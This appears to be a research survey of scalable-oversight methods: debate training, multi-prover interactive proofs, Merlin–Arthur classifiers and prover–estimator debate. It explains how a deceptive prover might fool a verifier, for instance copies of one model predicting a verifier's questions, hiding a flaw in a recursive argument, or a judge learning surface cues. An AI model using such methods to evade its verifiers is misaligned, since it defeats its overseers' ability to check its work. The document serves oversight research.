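When the pair consists of the two most common answers, the method shuffles their order. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right, so if it always came first, the model could earn reward by choosing the first solution without reading either.

Liu and colleagues justify the second stage with a simple model of group discussion. Let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that an agent gives to the correct answer after round *t*. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, then

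$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_{t-1} + C}$$

Here *S* is the weight of the evidence the agent has already absorbed, *C* is the weight each round adds, and *δ* measures how much more the agent's own critique of the discussion favours the correct answer than its existing belief did. An agent that only counts its peers' opinions has a *δ* of zero, so discussion does not improve its expected accuracy. Training is meant to make *δ* positive. Since *S* keeps growing, each further round helps less.

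The results fit this account. Five copies of Qwen3-8B answered problems from four mathematics benchmarks, read one another's answers, revised once and took a majority vote. Discussion lowered their average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but raised it from 56.7% to 61.6% after self-debate training. The model's accuracy when working alone also rose, from 52.7% to 56.3%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gained only 2.2 points in discussion.

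The second method, MADA-RL, comes from Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*. It starts from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters and trains separate add-on weights for two roles. Three generators learn to solve problems, and three critics learn to answer the same kind of problem after reading the generators' solutions. A critic's training signal is

$$A = 2\,(\text{correct} - \text{acc}_G) + \text{length bonus}$$

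where "correct" is 1 or 0 and acc<sub>G</sub> is the share of generators that got the problem right. Leaving length aside, a critic that answers correctly when only one of three generators did receives about +1.3. If all three were right, a correct critic gets nothing and a wrong one gets −2. The critic therefore gains most by catching mistakes that the generators made together.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.9% with the original model to 41.9%, both in the same two-round set-up. The special training signal may not be responsible, because critics trained without it reached 41.1% and the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues say they use "debate" in the deliberative sense and do not claim that their agents argue or persuade.

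Both methods train a skill close to a verifier's. Given two versions of the booking program from the first section, one of which never checks the next booking, a model trained this way might well pick the right one. But the flawed solutions in these training sets are unintentional mistakes, whereas a prover rewarded for having its program accepted would also supply comments and test results that made the missing check hard to notice. The same model also writes the solutions and chooses between them, so there is no weaker, trusted party to protect.

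### Fact-checkers trained on staged debates

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system in which two debaters argue for and against a claim, and a moderator rules that the evidence supports it, refutes it, is insufficient or conflicts. Recorded debates between human fact-checkers are scarce, so the researchers staged their own on 3,068 claims with known verdicts. An untrained moderator ruled correctly on 2,148 of them, and those debates became examples for the moderator to imitate. For the other 920, another model, the Corrector, saw the true verdict and wrote a justification for it based on the debate. The researchers then trained the moderator to prefer that justification to its own mistaken one.

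The table shows accuracy on 500 new claims. All four systems use Llama 3.1 8B to give the verdict.

| System | Evidence chosen by human fact-checkers | Evidence found by automatic search | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained moderator | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Model fine-tuned without debates | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| Moderator after imitation only | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Moderator after both stages | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

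After both stages of training, the moderator beat the model that never saw a debate by 3.0 points with the best evidence and 1.8 with search results. But the other model lacked the second stage. The closer comparison is after imitation alone, when the moderator did better with the best evidence but worse in the other two conditions. It had fewer examples to learn from, since it could imitate only its own successes. Much of the benefit may come from learning from corrected mistakes, which doesn't require a debate.

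Part of the improvement also came from the moderator overusing one verdict less. With search results as evidence, the untrained moderator wrongly called the evidence conflicting in 26.2% of the cases where that verdict didn't apply, compared with 1.5% after training. He and colleagues suspect that the untrained moderator avoided contradicting either debater. The 19-point rise in accuracy in the last column of the table is harder to explain by better reading of evidence, because there was none to read.

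Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, trained a prosecutor and a defender to argue over whether a YouTube video is a scam, and a judge to rule on the exchange. With Qwen3-VL 8B in all the roles, the judge was right on 93.4% of 1,324 test videos, compared with 92.7% for the same model fine-tuned on the same videos without debates. The judge trained on debates still scored 93.3% when it was given no debates at test time, so nearly all of the small gain in accuracy came from using debates as training data. Giving it debates at test time did reduce false accusations, from 6.1% to 4.4% of the innocent videos that contained scam-like features.

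### Learning what a winner sounds like

A verifier can learn to predict the labels on debate transcripts without following the arguments. Suppose the losing side in the training debates tends to repeat itself or make vague claims. A weak model can then predict the label just by spotting the vagueness, and its accuracy on new questions will look fine as long as the same debaters write the transcripts. But a newer debater may defend wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and one that trains to win will drop any habit that reveals when it is wrong. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its members learn the same cue and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The strong model may then learn the same error. Shi, Cheng and colleagues warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models overfit to their weak supervisors' wrong labels.

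The verifier might also learn to trust the critic instead of learning what to look for. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about debates over code, logic and mathematics, suggests that much of debate's performance there comes from critics who are better at telling correct from incorrect answers, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" their view. Training on transcripts from a reliable critic would reward that deference, and a less reliable critic could then easily mislead the verifier.

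Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues designed their training to account for a change in which model writes the arguments. Their debaters learned from arguments written by GPT-5.5, a much larger model. A judge trained only on GPT-5.5's arguments might do badly on the smaller debaters' arguments. It might also do badly if it trained on debates about videos the debaters had already trained on, since these debates would probably be better than any it would judge later. The researchers therefore split the training videos into two halves. A debater trained on each half wrote debates about the other, and the judge trained on these debates as well as GPT-5.5's arguments.

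Another test measured how easily a misleading argument could make the judge abandon a correct verdict. GPT-5.5 wrote arguments that quoted each video accurately but drew the wrong conclusion. After reading one of these arguments with no reply, the Qwen model fine-tuned without debates abandoned 12.9% of its correct verdicts, which was worse than the 8.5% for Qwen without any fine-tuning. The judge trained on debates abandoned 2.2%. With a second model, GLM-4.1V, training on debates instead of videos alone reduced the rate from 12.2% to 4.4%.

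This is good evidence that a verifier can learn to resist one kind of misleading argument. It doesn't test whether the judge can resist new debaters, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the misleading arguments in the judge's training data, though about other videos. It also doesn't show that splitting the videos helped, because the main ablations remove debate training as a whole. Larger models resisted the arguments without special training, with Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoning 0.7% of its correct verdicts and Claude Opus 5.5 abandoning 0.8%, so a more capable verifier may need less of this training.

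Neither Lang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a test with different debaters. The closest experiment tested the NYU judge with an unfamiliar Llama debater, but it had no matching set of familiar debaters to show how much the change reduced accuracy.

A proper test would not be hard to build. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) contains instructions that make a debater argue in a particular biased style. For anchoring, the debater keeps returning to a fact from its opening speech and measures every later point against it, while still answering its opponent. An experimenter could train a verifier on ordinary debates, then give these instructions only to the debater on the wrong side and measure how far the verifier's accuracy falls. Repeating this with the instructions given only to the debater on the right side would show whether the verifier was responding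 to the evidence or the style.

Even that would cover only styles that somebody thought to write down. A tougher test would be to freeze a verifier trained on transcripts, then reward new debaters for making it accept wrong answers, following Anil and colleagues' check on their image verifier. Lang and colleagues prompted their debaters but never rewarded them for winning, so their weak models have not faced an opponent that was trying to fool them.

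## What can a verifier learn by questioning several provers?

The verifiers in the previous sections read whatever the debaters or provers chose to send them. A verifier that asks questions can learn more, especially if it questions two provers separately and compares their answers, as police do with suspects. This can expose a lie even when the verifier can't work out the truth itself and neither prover is honest.

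### Catching a false claim about a graph

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Take four points with an edge between every pair, which makes six edges. Since each point is joined to all the others, the graph needs four colours. Two provers nevertheless claim that three are enough. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. Each round goes as follows:

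1. The verifier picks one of the six edges at random.
2. It asks the first prover for the colours of both ends.
3. It picks one of those two ends at random and asks the second prover for its colour.
4. It rejects the claim if the first prover's two colours are the same, or if the provers give different colours for the same point.

The second prover hears only the name of a point, so its plan must assign a fixed colour to each of the four points. With three colours, at least two points must share one, and an edge joins them. The verifier picks that edge with probability at least 1/6. To avoid immediate rejection, the first prover must name two different colours, so at least one of them conflicts with the second prover's plan. The verifier asks the second prover about that point with probability at least 1/2. Each round therefore exposes the lie with probability at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Choosing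 the plan at random doesn't help the provers, because this bound holds for every plan. Their chance of surviving 50 rounds, played one after another, is at most (11/12)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1.3%.

A single prover would avoid being caught every time. It can name two different colours for the ends of any edge the verifier asks about, and repeat its answer if the verifier asks again about one end. It can then invent a new colouring for the next edge. A second prover prevents this because it doesn't know which edge the first prover is describing.

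If the graph does have a three-colouring, honest provers can agree on one beforehand and pass every round. The verifier never has to find a colouring. But in this simple game the number of rounds has to grow with the graph, because with *m* edges, each round is guaranteed only a 1/(2*m*) chance of exposing provers who falsely claim a colouring.

### A general game for learned questioning

The colouring verifier follows a human-written script. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) studied whether neural networks could learn to question provers without such a script. In their main example, a strong model writes a program and a weaker verifier has to decide whether the program meets its specification. The verifier might send part of the code, or one prover's answer, to a second prover through a separate channel. For the booking program from the first section, the verifier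 could ask one prover what the program does with a request for 9:00 to 12:00, and ask the other only whether that request overlaps a booking from 11:00 to 13:00.

Their framework extends the game of Anil and colleagues to any number of provers and verifiers. A protocol specifies who may send messages to whom, and when. Several earlier proposals are special cases of the framework.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Questions it can settle with ideal players |
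|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | One, which wants the verifier to accept | The prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | One helpful, one misleading | One of them sends one message, and the verifier doesn't know which | MA, roughly NP with a verifier that can make random choices |
| Debate | Two, which want opposite verdicts | Many turns, which both provers see | PSPACE |
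| Neural interactive proof | One, which wants the verifier to accept | The verifier questions it over many turns | PSPACE |
| Two-prover neural interactive proof | Two, which both want the verifier to accept | The verifier questions them separately over many turns | NEXP |

NEXP is the class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, too long for the verifier to read. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

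In debate, the judge relies on the rivalry between two debaters who hear each other's arguments and defend different verdicts. In the two-prover protocol, both provers defend the same verdict, and the verifier relies on keeping them from communicating. The verifier can therefore catch a lie even when both provers are lying, whereas in a debate one debater has to argue for the truth. However, the verifier has to come up with the right question itself, because there is no opponent to raise objections. The cross-examination in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* is closer to debate, because the opposing debater asks the questions.

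### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Merlin–Arthur classifiers also use two provers, but the verifier asks no questions. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed them in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* so that the evidence behind a classification would be meaningful to people. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a piece of the input, such as part of an image, and one of the provers chooses that piece. Merlin wants Arthur to name the right class, and Morgana wants him to name the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the piece, and he may answer "Don't know!".

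Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from cheating together. Suppose that the images show either boats or islands, and that sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would then be right every time, although an outsider could learn nothing about the class from the patches. Morgana can exploit this code by sending a patch of sky from a boat picture, which makes Arthur classify the picture as an island. Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know!" to sea and sky, and Merlin has to switch to features that appear in only one class.

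Wäldchen and colleagues prove a guarantee based on this. Suppose Arthur and Morgana both play as well as possible, and let *ε* be the share of images on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana tricks Arthur into naming the wrong one. Then Merlin's features completely determine the class within some set containing at least 1 − *ε* of the images. A second theorem allows all three players to be imperfect. Neither theorem assumes that a perfect verifier exists, and experimenters can measure completeness and soundness on test data.

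The guarantee covers only a subset of the images because evidence can withstand an adversary and still be uninformative if the cases that would expose it are concentrated in a few images. In one constructed example, the first class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one that shows six fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits and one that shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can. Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures whatever Morgana does, because she can exploit this code only in the two crowded pictures. Yet each particular fish or fruit appears once in each class, so it does not indicate the class. Wäldchen and colleagues have a measure of this concentration, but they note that it is difficult to calculate for complex data.

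### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Hammond and Adam-Day define their players' losses by their worst mistakes rather than their average ones. Let *ε*<sub>c</sub> be the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any correct program, and *ε*<sub>s</sub> its highest probability of accepting any incorrect one. The losses are

$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s, \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_s$$

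Suppose the verifier rejects one correct program 10% of the time, accepts one deceptive buggy program 30% of the time, and errs less often on all other programs of each kind. The verifier's loss is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the prover's is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Both players gain if the verifier rejects fewer correct programs, but the prover also gains if the verifier accepts more buggy ones.

A proof system counts as valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. This is a weak requirement, since a verifier that accepts everything has errors that add up to exactly 1. But a verifier that meets it can in theory repeat the questioning until both errors are small.

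The main theorem is that, for any problem with a valid proof system, the players have found one if and only if they are at an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium. Anil and colleagues had a similar result, but it required a verifier that is never fooled. Hammond and Adam-Day show that with imperfect verifiers, the equivalence between equilibrium and validity fails in the one-message game. That game's losses are averages, so a verifier can score well by getting one common case right at the expense of the others, which worst-case losses prevent.

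A matching theorem covers two provers. The provers may agree on a strategy and share random numbers before the questions start, so the verifier has to withstand any plan they could make.

Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach such an equilibrium. One obstacle is that the worst-case error is the maximum over all possible programs, while a training set contains only some of them. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average error can be enough for sufficiently regular problems. For other problems, they suggest adding an adversary that searches for the correct and incorrect programs on which the verifier does worst.

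The other obstacle is that the verifier has to lead, which means adjusting its questions while accounting for how the prover would adapt to each adjustment. The textbook update requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which is impossible for a large language model. Approximations that need less computation exist, but some may never converge. Hammond and Adam-Day did not use these more advanced methods in their experiments, so we can infer little from the theorems about the verifiers they trained.

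Designers can avoid searching for an equilibrium by writing the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes self-proving models, which learn to convince such a fixed verifier. Soundness then holds against every prover by design, and training only has to make the model convincing on typical inputs.

That can still be difficult, as Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found when they tested ten frontier models as provers in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. In one of their problems, the model has to show that two graphs are different. The verifier secretly picks one graph, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it picked. If the graphs are the same, the model can only guess.

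Across three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier on an average of 25 of the 36 tasks that needed one message and 21 of the 40 that needed a conversation. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra managed about 20 and 9. Sol failed eight of the conversational tasks despite finding the right method, for reasons that included mistakes with the protocol or its tools. Shu and colleagues picked tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, and they set time limits, so everyday questions may be easier. Still, a strict verifier would have rejected many true claims from a capable prover.

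### Learning to question in practice

Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment used small networks and pairs of graphs with about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs were isomorphic, meaning identical apart from how their points are labelled. The prover's network had five layers for analysing graphs and the verifier's had two. The experimenters also picked pairs that a two-layer network could not always tell apart by itself. The players' messages were points in the graphs.

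The verifier learned to classify the pairs of graphs almost perfectly when it had one prover and many turns. It did not improve with the one-message game, debate or the two-prover protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which is easy to solve by questioning. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can keep finding a similar point, the graphs are probably the same.

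In the one-message game the verifier can't ask anything, so it can't use this method. With two provers the verifier can use it, since it could ignore one of them, but the method is harder to learn. The protocol that is strongest in theory therefore failed on a problem that one of its special cases solves, which suggests that the difficulty was in the training.

The second experiment was closer to real oversight. Hammond and Adam-Day used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct Python solution and one with a bug that GPT-4o-mini had inserted. The median bug changed seven characters, and every bug made the program fail at least one test. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In the single-prover protocol, the prover had to argue that the program was correct whether or not it was, and the verifier knew that half of the programs were buggy.

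The experimenters trained both models through eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models played the game, and the experimenters kept the conversations in which a model earned a reward, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of that model on everything kept so far. For the verifier, they kept the conversations that ended in the right verdict.

Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The one-prover and two-prover questioning protocols gained the most, about 11% each. To measure worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. The two-prover protocol had the fewest of these. A second prover made no clear difference to average accuracy, but it may have helped with the hardest programs.

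It isn't clear that cross-examination was responsible. Hammond and Adam-Day print two conversations from this protocol, one from before training and one from after. In both, the verifier asks the provers different questions and never uses one prover's answer to check the other's. The second prover may have helped by giving the verifier more explanations to read.

The worst-case measure also favours inconsistent verifiers over consistent ones with the same average accuracy. Suppose two verifiers are each right 70% of the time. If one always gives the same verdict on the same program, it is wrong ten times out of ten on 30% of programs. If the other has an independent 30% chance of error each time it judges any program, it is wrong all ten times on about six programs in a million. After training, the lone verifier in the experiment was usually either always right or always wrong about a program,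 while most of the questioning protocols produced more varied verdicts. That variation alone may account for part of their advantage on this measure.

### A better-trained baseline

The 11% gain was over a lone verifier that rejected too many programs, as did the verifier in the debate protocol. Expert iteration made this worse because it trains the verifier only on its correct verdicts. Suppose half the programs work, and a verifier rejects 80% of programs whether or not they work. Out of 100 programs, it correctly rejects 40 and correctly accepts 10, so its next training set has four rejections for every acceptance, which reinforces its bias toward rejection.

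Debate was prone to the same problem for another reason, since the debater arguing for rejection needs to find only one flaw. Hammond and Adam-Day think this and the training method together explain why debate did worse than the questioning protocols.

To fix the imbalance, the experimenters replaced the verifier's own verdict with the true label in 80% of the training conversations at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. The lone verifier became much more accurate. The interactive protocols' average accuracy changed little, with some improving and others getting worse, so the advantage of questioning over working alone must have shrunk. But every protocol improved on the worst-case measure, and debate did particularly well. Which protocol looks best therefore depends partly on how the verifier is trained, so debate's weak result in the first comparison is less informative about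 debate than it seems.

### Can copies of one model be kept apart?

Developers would probably use two copies of the same model as provers, as Hammond and Adam-Day did with GPT-4o. In theory, this does not weaken the method, even though two copies could work out the same lie without communicating. The two-prover theorem holds even if the provers agree on everything in advance, and two copies of one model can do no better than that. In the colouring game, copies that have memorised the same false colouring still have a 1/12 chance of being caught in every round, because no false colouring fits all six edges.

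Honest provers even need some coordination. A triangle has six valid three-colourings. If two honest provers each choose one at random, they will give the same colour for a point a third of the time. When their answers differ, the verifier will conclude that they are lying. Honest explanations of a program can differ in the same way, so a verifier has to learn which differences are contradictions.

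The provers must not know each other's questions. They could learn them through shared memory or a common log, or guess them if the verifier is predictable. For example, if the four points in the colouring game are numbered 1 to 4 and the verifier always asks the second prover about the lower-numbered end of an edge, it never asks that prover about point 4. The provers can then agree on three different colours for points 1, 2 and 3, and the first prover can give point 4 whatever colour suits the edge in question. They escape detection every time, even though the verifier still picks its edges at random.

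A scripted verifier can avoid this by using a random number generator. A trained language model tends to ask the questions that the code suggests, and another copy of the prover could probably anticipate many of them. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report how well their provers could predict each other's questions. An experimenter could measure this by showing one prover a program and asking it to guess what the verifier had asked the other. The experimenter could also test whether provers trained together against one verifier survive cross-examination more often than provers trained separately.

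Copies also share honest mistakes. The colouring game works because a false claim in the game must lead to a contradiction somewhere, but many false claims elsewhere do not. If both copies misread a specification in the same way, they can answer every question about the program consistently and still be wrong. The questions about the booking program avoid this problem because the verifier can check for itself that 9:00 to 12:00 overlaps 11:00 to 13:00. Comparing answers is most useful when a consistent lie would have to include a falsehood that the verifier can check this easily.

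### When one prover is enough

Instead of keeping two provers apart, a verifier can use cryptography to stop a single prover from changing its colouring to suit the question. The prover writes down a colour for each point and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. The verifier then asks it to reveal the colours at both ends of a random edge, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. At least one of the six edges joins two points of the same colour, so the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/6, twice the guarantee with two provers. This assumes that the prover doesn't have enough computing power to forge a fingerprint.

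Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this idea in *How to Avoid Debate* to oversee long computations with a single prover. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth, and that developers may not be able to arrange this.

Theorists had turned to debate because oversight often depends on an oracle whose workings nobody can write out, such as a person's judgment or the contents of the web. Classical single-prover proofs can settle everything in PSPACE, but only for computations that are fully defined in mathematical terms. The classical results fail when the computation consults an oracle, while the corresponding result for debate still holds.

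No single-prover method can work for every such computation. Suppose that the result depends on whether an even or odd number of a thousand human judgments are "yes". Changing any one of them changes the result, so the verifier would have to check all thousand. Chen and colleagues therefore add conditions. Their main one is robustness, which means that the result stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their cryptographic protocol for this case works as follows:

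1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It sends the verifier a fingerprint of this record.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the result stays correct when up to 5% of the answers are wrong, the verifier needs 40 checks, even if the computation used 10,000 answers from people. A prover that falsified more than 5% of the answers in the record would pass all 40 checks less than 14% of the time. If it falsified fewer, the result would still be right. Chen and colleagues also give versions that work against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more conversation and, if later questions depend on earlier answers, more checks.

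For computations that are not robust, a single check is enough if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal any difference. A database can be converted into this form if the verifier can look up values of the polynomial as well as the original entries. Human judgment has no known structure of this kind, so the protocol suits questions about stored data better than questions of quality.

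Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in experiments, and they list which oversight tasks are robust as an open question. They consider robustness a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. But one of their own examples, a model writing a long legal contract, may not meet this requirement, because every passage has to be correct. If one passage out of 10,000 were wrong, 40 random checks would find it only 0.4% of the time.

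Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority view. That protects against scattered errors, but a dishonest prover could concentrate its false answers on the contract's one bad passage. Similarly, a random sample of requests could easily miss the booking program's bug. The verifier also needs a description of the computation it wants checked, which it won't have for tasks that nobody knows how to do. For the contract, an opponent that has read every passage has a clear advantage over random checks because it can point to the bad one. The judge then needs only one human judgment to confirm that the passage is bad.

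## Can an estimator replace one of the debaters?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned the idea of an opponent who points out the one bad passage into a protocol with proofs. The protocol requires the first debater to write out the complete argument in advance, which is impractical for very large tasks. Recursive debate expands only the part in dispute, but it lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Prover–estimator debate is meant to fix this by having the second debater estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw.

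### Checking one step of a long argument

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more work to win than to solve the problem, and that the judge needs far less. The original proofs by Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The simplest version of the newer protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the work that led to her answer.
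2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, then rules on it.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, Alice wins whichever one Bob names. Some steps depend on human opinion, such as whether a contract clause is clear. The debaters predict those opinions from what they have learned about people, and only the judge asks a person, so the number of human judgments per debate stays constant however long the work is. After training, the debate still runs but nobody consults a person, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

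This version relies on cross-examination, which here means that the judge may read selected parts of the transcript and everyone may question copies of the debaters that haven't seen the rest of the debate. Without it, the debaters have to search for the error by repeated halving. Alice describes the state of the work at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. The judge still needs few human judgments, but has to read a description of the entire state of the work in every round. With cross-examination, the judge reads little more than the disputed step.

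People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice predicts how likely a person is to agree with a step. In their example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and predicts a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the debate continues with an answer drawn at random using Alice's probability. For the draw, each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number, and they add the two numbers in a way that stops either side from controlling the result.

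The number of ratings grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far small shifts in people's judgments can move the final answer. If *K* stays fixed, longer work doesn't require more ratings. But with the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires almost 20 million ratings. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of ratings grows, but the protocol as written requires too many to run in practice.

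A more basic problem is that Alice's argument must be complete. For a large program, she would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible objection before Bob raises it.

### How a hidden flaw defeats recursive debate

In recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks the one he doubts, and Alice splits that one. They continue until the judge can check the remaining claim directly. Alice only has to write out one branch of the argument, but Bob has to know which branch to follow.

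Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 is not prime, it must have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. Alice therefore splits her claim into four:

- No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051.
- No number from 24 to 45 divides it.
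- No number from 46 to 67 divides it.
- No number from 68 to 89 divides it.

The last subclaim is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can find these factors in a few minutes, but neither debater could factor a 617-digit product of two similar-sized primes, so suppose they can't factor 8,051 either. Bob knows that one subclaim is false but has to guess which, and Alice splits whichever one he picks, until the judge checks a single possible factor. The chance that this factor is 83 is about 1 in 88. For the 617-digit number, the chance of reaching a prime factor would be less than 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>.

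The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists there is a flaw somewhere. The number 8,053 is prime, so the same four-part argument about it would be correct. A dishonest Bob could still insist that it contained a flaw he couldn't locate, and the debate would look the same to the judge as one where the flaw was real.

A judge could also run the Miller–Rabin test. The example stands for harder questions, where the debaters have good reason to doubt a conclusion but can't pass that reason on to the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for relying on debate to train a superintelligent system.

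### Betting against the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the dishonest side do the searching. Before the debate starts, the prover gives its answer and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
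3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from those probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance combines the labels into a verdict on the current claim.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the prover can't tailor it to how the debate went.

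Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the estimator's probability for the current claim when *k* rounds remain before the judge's check. Let *a*<sub>k</sub> be +1 if the prover calls that probability too low, −1 if it calls it too high and 0 otherwise. Let *m*<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the combined verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and let *h* be the judge's ruling in the same form. The prover earns

$$R_k = r^k\,a_k\,(m_k - p_k) \quad \text{in each round, and} \quad R_0 = a_0\,(h - p_0) \quad \text{at the end.}$$

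The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The factor *r* is less than 1, so later rounds count for more and the judge's ruling counts most. If a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer, the prover also earns a small opening reward of *r*<sup>d+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of rounds before the judge's check.

In the debate about 8,051, the estimator runs the quick test and assigns the claim a probability of 0. It then assigns equal probability to each of the four ranges being the only one that contains a factor, so each subclaim has a 75% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent because every draw makes one subclaim, and therefore the main claim, false. The prover earns nothing in this round.

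The prover then has to bet against one of the 75% estimates. Suppose it says 75% is too low for one range, and the judge can check that whole range. The prover gains 0.25 if the range contains no factor and loses 0.75 if it does. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is will break even on average (¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0), so the estimator avoids the trap without locating the flaw.

A prover that secretly knew the factor could win every such bet. The theory deals with this by giving the estimator somewhat more computing power than the prover and letting it consult the prover's strategy.

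### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator could also be dishonest and make a true conclusion look false by assigning slightly too low a probability to each of many true subclaims. The protocol protects an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion's probability much. In a *ρ*-stable argument, if the estimator's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most *ε*, the probability of the main claim is wrong by at most *ρ* × *ε*.

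Suppose the claim that caffeine helps learning rests on a majority vote of three sound trials. Overturning the claim would require at least two of them to fail, so *ρ* is 1.5. In the argument about 8,051, one false subclaim out of four is enough, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 10,000 necessary steps, *ρ* is 10,000 if the prover lists them all at once.

The next table shows the prover's average earnings in the caffeine debate, with one round before the judge's check. The factor *r* is 1/*ρ*, or ⅔. The claim is true, and the honest prover says so.

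| The estimator's probabilities | Opening reward | Round 1 | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the claim, 100% for each trial | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the claim, 40% for each trial | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the estimator rates the claim as doubtful but all three trials as sound, and is penalized for the contradiction in round 1. In the third row, it rates the trials as doubtful too. If it treats them as independent, they give the claim a probability of 35%, which is close to the 40% it stated, so it loses nothing in round 1. But the prover then picks any one of the trials and says that 40% is too low, and the judge confirms that the trial is sound. The estimator does best by giving honest probabilities from the start. If the claim were false and the estimator gave it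 a probability of 0, a prover that called it true would not get the opening reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem shows that an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*<sup>d+1</sup> on average against any estimator, however powerful. It also shows that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average earnings to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. A prover that expects to face such an estimator therefore does best by answering correctly, and at equilibrium it is wrong on only a small share of questions. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original theorem.

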